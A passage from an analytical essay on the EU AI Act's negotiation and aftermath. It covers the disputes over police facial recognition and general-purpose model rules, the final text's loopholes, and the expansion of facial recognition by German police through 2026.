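Governments argued for exceptions by citing cases such as a missing child or an imminent terrorist attack, and the EPP appealed to public safety. These cases are awkward for Parliament's position, because under its ban police could not have searched live camera footage for an abducted child's face, even with a court order. They could have searched recordings with a judge's authorisation, but that search may come too late.

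Breyer answered that the exceptions would in effect cancel the ban, because the police are always seeking many people on a judge's warrant, and software has to scan every passer-by to find even one of them. He is right that the software has to scan everyone, but whether the scanning becomes permanent depends on how courts and authorities handle the approvals. EDRi wrote that the Commission's draft would have permitted cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants, but this claim omits the draft's limits on time and place and the approval required for each use. EDRi's better argument comes from the EU's data protection supervisor, who pointed out that police routinely cite terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance.

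Breyer also claimed that live facial surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack, and EDRi complained that the security industry had published no evidence of its benefits. Neither statement proves that the technology is useless, but under the rule Jakubowska had proposed in the podcast, governments had to show that they needed it. Parliament's negotiators met the Council almost immediately after the vote. By then, several governments had already declared that they would not accept a ban on biometric identification.

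## The trilogue, the final law and what followed

### The dispute over general-purpose models

Shortly before the decisive talks in December 2023, some observers feared that the law would fail because of a dispute over general-purpose AI models, often called foundation models, rather than over surveillance. A company trains such a model once, on huge amounts of text or images, and then it or its customers build many different products on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The Commission had written its draft before ChatGPT appeared and sorted AI systems into tiers by what people use them for, so a model without a fixed purpose fitted none of them.

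In June 2023, Parliament had proposed requiring providers of all foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, document each model and register it in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in November. They wanted the Act to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct. Companies would publish "model cards" describing what each model could and could not do, and would at first face no penalties. The three governments feared that strict rules would hold back European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Two of the European companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister,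 was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Large American companies had also argued that responsibility should lie mainly with whoever puts a model to a risky use.

This argument has some merit because the same model can write birthday verses and sort job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. But a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law puts all the duties on that firm, the company that can correct faults in the model is not required to do so.

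The negotiators apparently settled the matter at their first meeting in December, Henning reported. They agreed on two tiers of duties, divided largely by computing power, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024). All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attacks.

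The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^24 operations for 10 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 for 20 trillion, which is above it. The amount of computation is easy to estimate before a model comes out, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and better training methods can keep a capable model below the threshold. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

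In December 2023, the threshold probably covered OpenAI's GPT-4 but no model from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The two start-ups avoided the heavier duties for the time being, though the lighter ones became law. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, called the deal a "shop window" success at the expense of business and society, and complained that the rules on generative AI went too far. The German AI Association's *EU AI Act* (2023), by contrast, called the deal a decisive step towards legal certainty.

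netzpolitik.org seems to have given this dispute much less room than surveillance. Henning covered it in a paragraph, and Daniel Leisegang returned to it briefly in February 2024. No article by Köver on general-purpose models can be found.

### The December deal and the Council's demands

At their second meeting, the negotiators turned to the bans and the exceptions for security authorities. They reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. The site's first article about the deal, which *Schlagwort* lists without a byline, reported that the governments had apparently prevailed on biometric video surveillance and predictive policing.

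Henning then published the list of changes the Council had demanded during the talks. The most surprising demand was to permit software that uses biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, political opinion, religion, union membership or sexual orientation, if such a characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The Council gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told Henning that the governments apparently wanted to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable.

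| | Council's demand, December 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with exceptions, including suspects in 19 kinds of offence | Ban with exceptions, including suspects in 16 kinds of offence |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk, with notice to the authorities | High-risk, with approval required for some searches |
| Sorting people by sensitive characteristics | Ban, except where linked to a crime or threat | Ban, with an exception for sorting biometric data in policing |
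| Emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | As the Council demanded |
| Predictive policing | Ban on opening an investigation solely because of a forecast | Ban on forecasts about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping pictures for face databases | Ban | Ban |

Even the Council's list was stricter than the Commission's draft on live identification in one respect. It required offences to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three, and it cut the categories of offence from 32 to 19, leaving out fraud and forgery. A court would also have to approve each search or, in urgent cases, confirm it following a request made within 48 hours. The governments had moved towards Parliament, but only on how the police would use live identification. Parliament did not want the police to have that power.

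Parliament's negotiators were not united either. According to Henning, who drew on reporting by Euractiv, Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, both supported the Council's demands for a time. García Pérez's party was in government in Spain, which chaired the Council and wanted a success. Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, held out, and Parliament finally answered with its own list of demands for more bans.

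### What changed in the written text

In the December deal, negotiators agreed that police could search recordings for people already convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but left open which crimes would count. The Spanish presidency of the Council then wrote the legal text, dated 22 December. When it circulated in January, several members of Parliament did not recognise it as what they had agreed to. People close to Parliament's delegation complained, "We were ripped off."

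Police still had to show a connection to an offence, but it no longer had to be a serious one. To search recordings for a known suspect, they needed approval from a court or another authority whose decision was binding, and they could request it up to 48 hours after starting. They needed no approval for the initial identification of an unknown suspect, provided they relied on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the offence.

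Svenja Hahn, a German liberal (FDP) who had negotiated for her group in Parliament, told netzpolitik.org that police could now use facial recognition even for minor offences. The original article and its author remain unidentified, but Bodoky (2024) reported her criticism in mid-January in *EU*. She also objected that the text did not define when a search counts as retrospective, so a delay of a few minutes might be enough to avoid the rules on live identification. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi added that governments could use retrospective searches to enforce national criminal law, for example against abortions in Poland. Hahn called the text an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

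Her first objection is well founded. The second applies less clearly, because the Act still counts short delays as live use. But the Act does not set a limit in minutes, and a court may have to set one.

The text can be defended, but the defence explains the 48 hours better than it explains the exemption. Detectives often begin with a picture of an unknown robber or burglar and need a name before they can proceed. They might lose the trail if they had to wait for a judge each time, and a list of serious crimes would leave out offences that matter greatly to their victims, such as stalking. The text also forbids searches with no link to an offence, a concrete threat or a missing person, as well as decisions that harm someone solely on the basis of a match. National law can be stricter. However, a judge does not need a suspect's name to examine whether a search is justified, and an unknown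 person in a crowd is the most likely to be confused with somebody else.

Köver's main contribution on the final law was *Die sieben quälendsten Fragen zur KI-Verordnung* ("The seven most agonising questions about the AI Act"), written with Leisegang and Sebastian Meineck and published on 26 January 2024. FIfF-Kommunikation, a German journal on computing and society, reprinted it in its issue *#FIfFKon2023* (2024). Four of the seven questions are about surveillance, borders and national security, and none is about general-purpose models.

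The three journalists wrote that the Act neither banned biometric surveillance nor strictly restricted it. That description fits searches of recordings but is too sweeping for live identification, which police may use only for the listed purposes, with prior approval and under a national law that permits it. The journalists acknowledged that a court has to approve such use, but did not consider this a high hurdle in practice. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's data protection commissioner, told them that the rules on recordings could seriously damage people's expectation of remaining anonymous in public, and with it their freedom to assemble and speak.

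They also found good news in the right to complain to a supervisory authority, the duties for high-risk systems and the ban on scraping facial images. Above all, they welcomed a ban on predictive policing. The December deal had still treated predictive policing as high-risk, so the written text was stricter on this point.

They overestimated this ban, though. It covers only forecasts that rest *solely* on a person's profile or character, as their own quotation from the text shows. Police can still support an officer's judgement with software that takes arrests or other facts into account, and can forecast where crimes will happen. Amsterdam's Top400 required an arrest and further conditions, so the ban would probably not have stopped it even if the law had counted the checklist as AI.

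### Borders and national security

Köver, Leisegang and Meineck found that people fleeing to Europe could expect little protection from the Act. The restrictions on live facial recognition do not apply to border controls, which do not count as publicly accessible spaces under the law. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public and journalists cannot see. Border guards may also use emotion recognition, so a successor to iBorderCtrl would be high-risk but legal. Jakubowska told the journalists that the exceptions suggested people on the move did not deserve the same rights as everyone else.

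The article is less precise about one exception. The three journalists wrote that two people must check the results of every high-risk system, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum. In the text that Henning published, this rule covered only remote biometric identification. The final Act keeps the Council's condition that the exception applies only where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. Governments can easily meet this condition through national law, so the criticism holds, but the Act itself does not remove the check everywhere at the border.

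The final law requires AI components already in use in the EU's databases for visas, asylum and police searches to comply by the end of 2030. This improves on the Commission's draft, which would have exempted them indefinitely, but it does not help asylum seekers whom these systems assess before then.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security. Neither the Commission nor Parliament had wanted this exception, and 150 organisations had asked the German economy and justice ministers in September 2023 to prevent it. Köver and the other two journalists feared that governments would label any use they liked as national security. They cited the Pegasus spyware, which Köver had covered before. Its maker sells it for national security, but governments in Hungary, Poland, Greece and Spain had used such spyware against journalists and opposition politicians. Because the exception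 covers only exclusive use, a police force that also uses a system for ordinary crimes has to follow the Act. This is difficult for outsiders to check if the government keeps the use secret.

### Adoption

France tried to delay the governments' vote on the text because President Emmanuel Macron feared too much regulation of general-purpose models and wanted looser rules on biometrics. In Germany, digital minister Volker Wissing (FDP) hesitated partly because he thought the hurdles for searching recordings were too low. Leisegang reported that the law would probably have failed if Germany had joined France, Italy and some smaller countries. Three days before the vote, the German government announced that it would agree. On 2 February 2024, the governments' representatives approved the text, which ended fears of a German, French and Italian blockade, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining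 the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. It came into force on 1 August 2024. MEPs could not restore their old position on facial recognition in the final vote without risking the whole law so close to the European elections, so the large majority does not show how much they supported the police exceptions.

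In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) acknowledged basic safeguards such as mandatory assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, but saw "glaring loopholes" and called on member states to close them. In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, the EDRi network (2024) called the bans disappointingly full of holes, but also saw "silver linings" because the law gave campaigners new opportunities to oppose surveillance in public spaces.

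### The rules on models take effect

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In July 2025, the Commission received the final code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. While experts were drafting it, civil society groups and MEPs complained that companies had too much influence and that the code might do more to guard against hypothetical catastrophes than against discrimination.

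OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of binding duties, but this code is a way to comply with binding duties, which also apply to companies that do not sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are so recent that it is hard to judge Bitkom's warning that the law would weigh European companies down.

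The high-risk rules matter most for police and border authorities. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new deadlines would be December 2027 for uses such as policing, migration and employment, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready. Four groups in Parliament criticised the softening of AI and data protection rules, while conservatives welcomed the plan in principle. A postponement would delay the Act's few safeguards for people whom the police search for in recordings.

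### Facial recognition by the German police

When Parliament adopted the Act, German organisations warned in an open letter that the law's exceptions invited governments across Europe to expand surveillance (AlgorithmWatch, 2024). They asked the Bundestag to use the clause that permits stricter national rules on live and retrospective identification.

German governments instead moved to expand facial recognition. Later in 2024, the Ampel itself tried to let the police compare faces with pictures from the internet, but the bill failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. The conservatives and Social Democrats, who have governed since May 2025, revived the idea, and the Bundestag's research service examined it. In the summer of 2025, Hesse became the first state to use live facial recognition regularly, around Frankfurt's main station. In a motion to the Bundestag, the Left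 party called this a breach in the dam and also mentioned plans for facial recognition in football stadiums.

AlgorithmWatch (2026) listed the powers in the federal government's security package that April. Federal police forces could search the internet for a face to avert a danger, and criminal investigators could do so to identify or find suspects and witnesses. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees could do the same with asylum seekers who have no valid passport. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (2026) described a wave of such laws at federal level and in many states. In *Es geht um Entscheidungen über Menschenleben*, Biselli (2026) reported on a further bill to increase automation in asylum and immigration offices. The federal integration commissioner welcomed the bill, while human rights organisations warned of discrimination.

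This confirms the prediction that governments would expand surveillance, but it does not show that the Act caused the expansion. German police were searching face databases long before the Act, which gives police no powers beyond those in national law. In one respect, the Act even hinders the government's plans, because it bans AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping. Searching the internet for a face within seconds requires millions of pictures that have already been collected and measured, so civil rights organisations argue that the plans break EU law. The government might answer that it would search in a targeted way or use a database that someone else had built, and the courts would have to decide whether that complies with the Act.

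The ban has had little visible effect. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, examined PimEyes, a search engine that uses a single photo of a person to find other pictures of them online. Customers in Germany can look up 75 faces a day for €32.90 a month. The ban has applied since February 2025, but Germany had no agency to enforce it until the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency for telecommunications and energy networks, took on the task in the summer of 2026. The agency told Köver that it had received one complaint and would not comment on current or planned proceedings. It can open an investigation without a complaint and may already have done so. It would first have to establish whether PimEyes falls under the ban, which Köver considers very likely.

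Eight days later, Rochel (2026) reported on a case from Ulm in *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* for netzpolitik.org. A police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists is said to have used facial recognition to identify other people at a demonstration who had nothing to do with the investigation. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings civil rights cases to court, considers this unlawful and accuses the police of investigating at random. If the account is correct, this is the kind of search Kelber warned of in January 2024. The Act's rule against searches without a link to an offence might cover it, but only if that rule was already in force when the officer ran the search.
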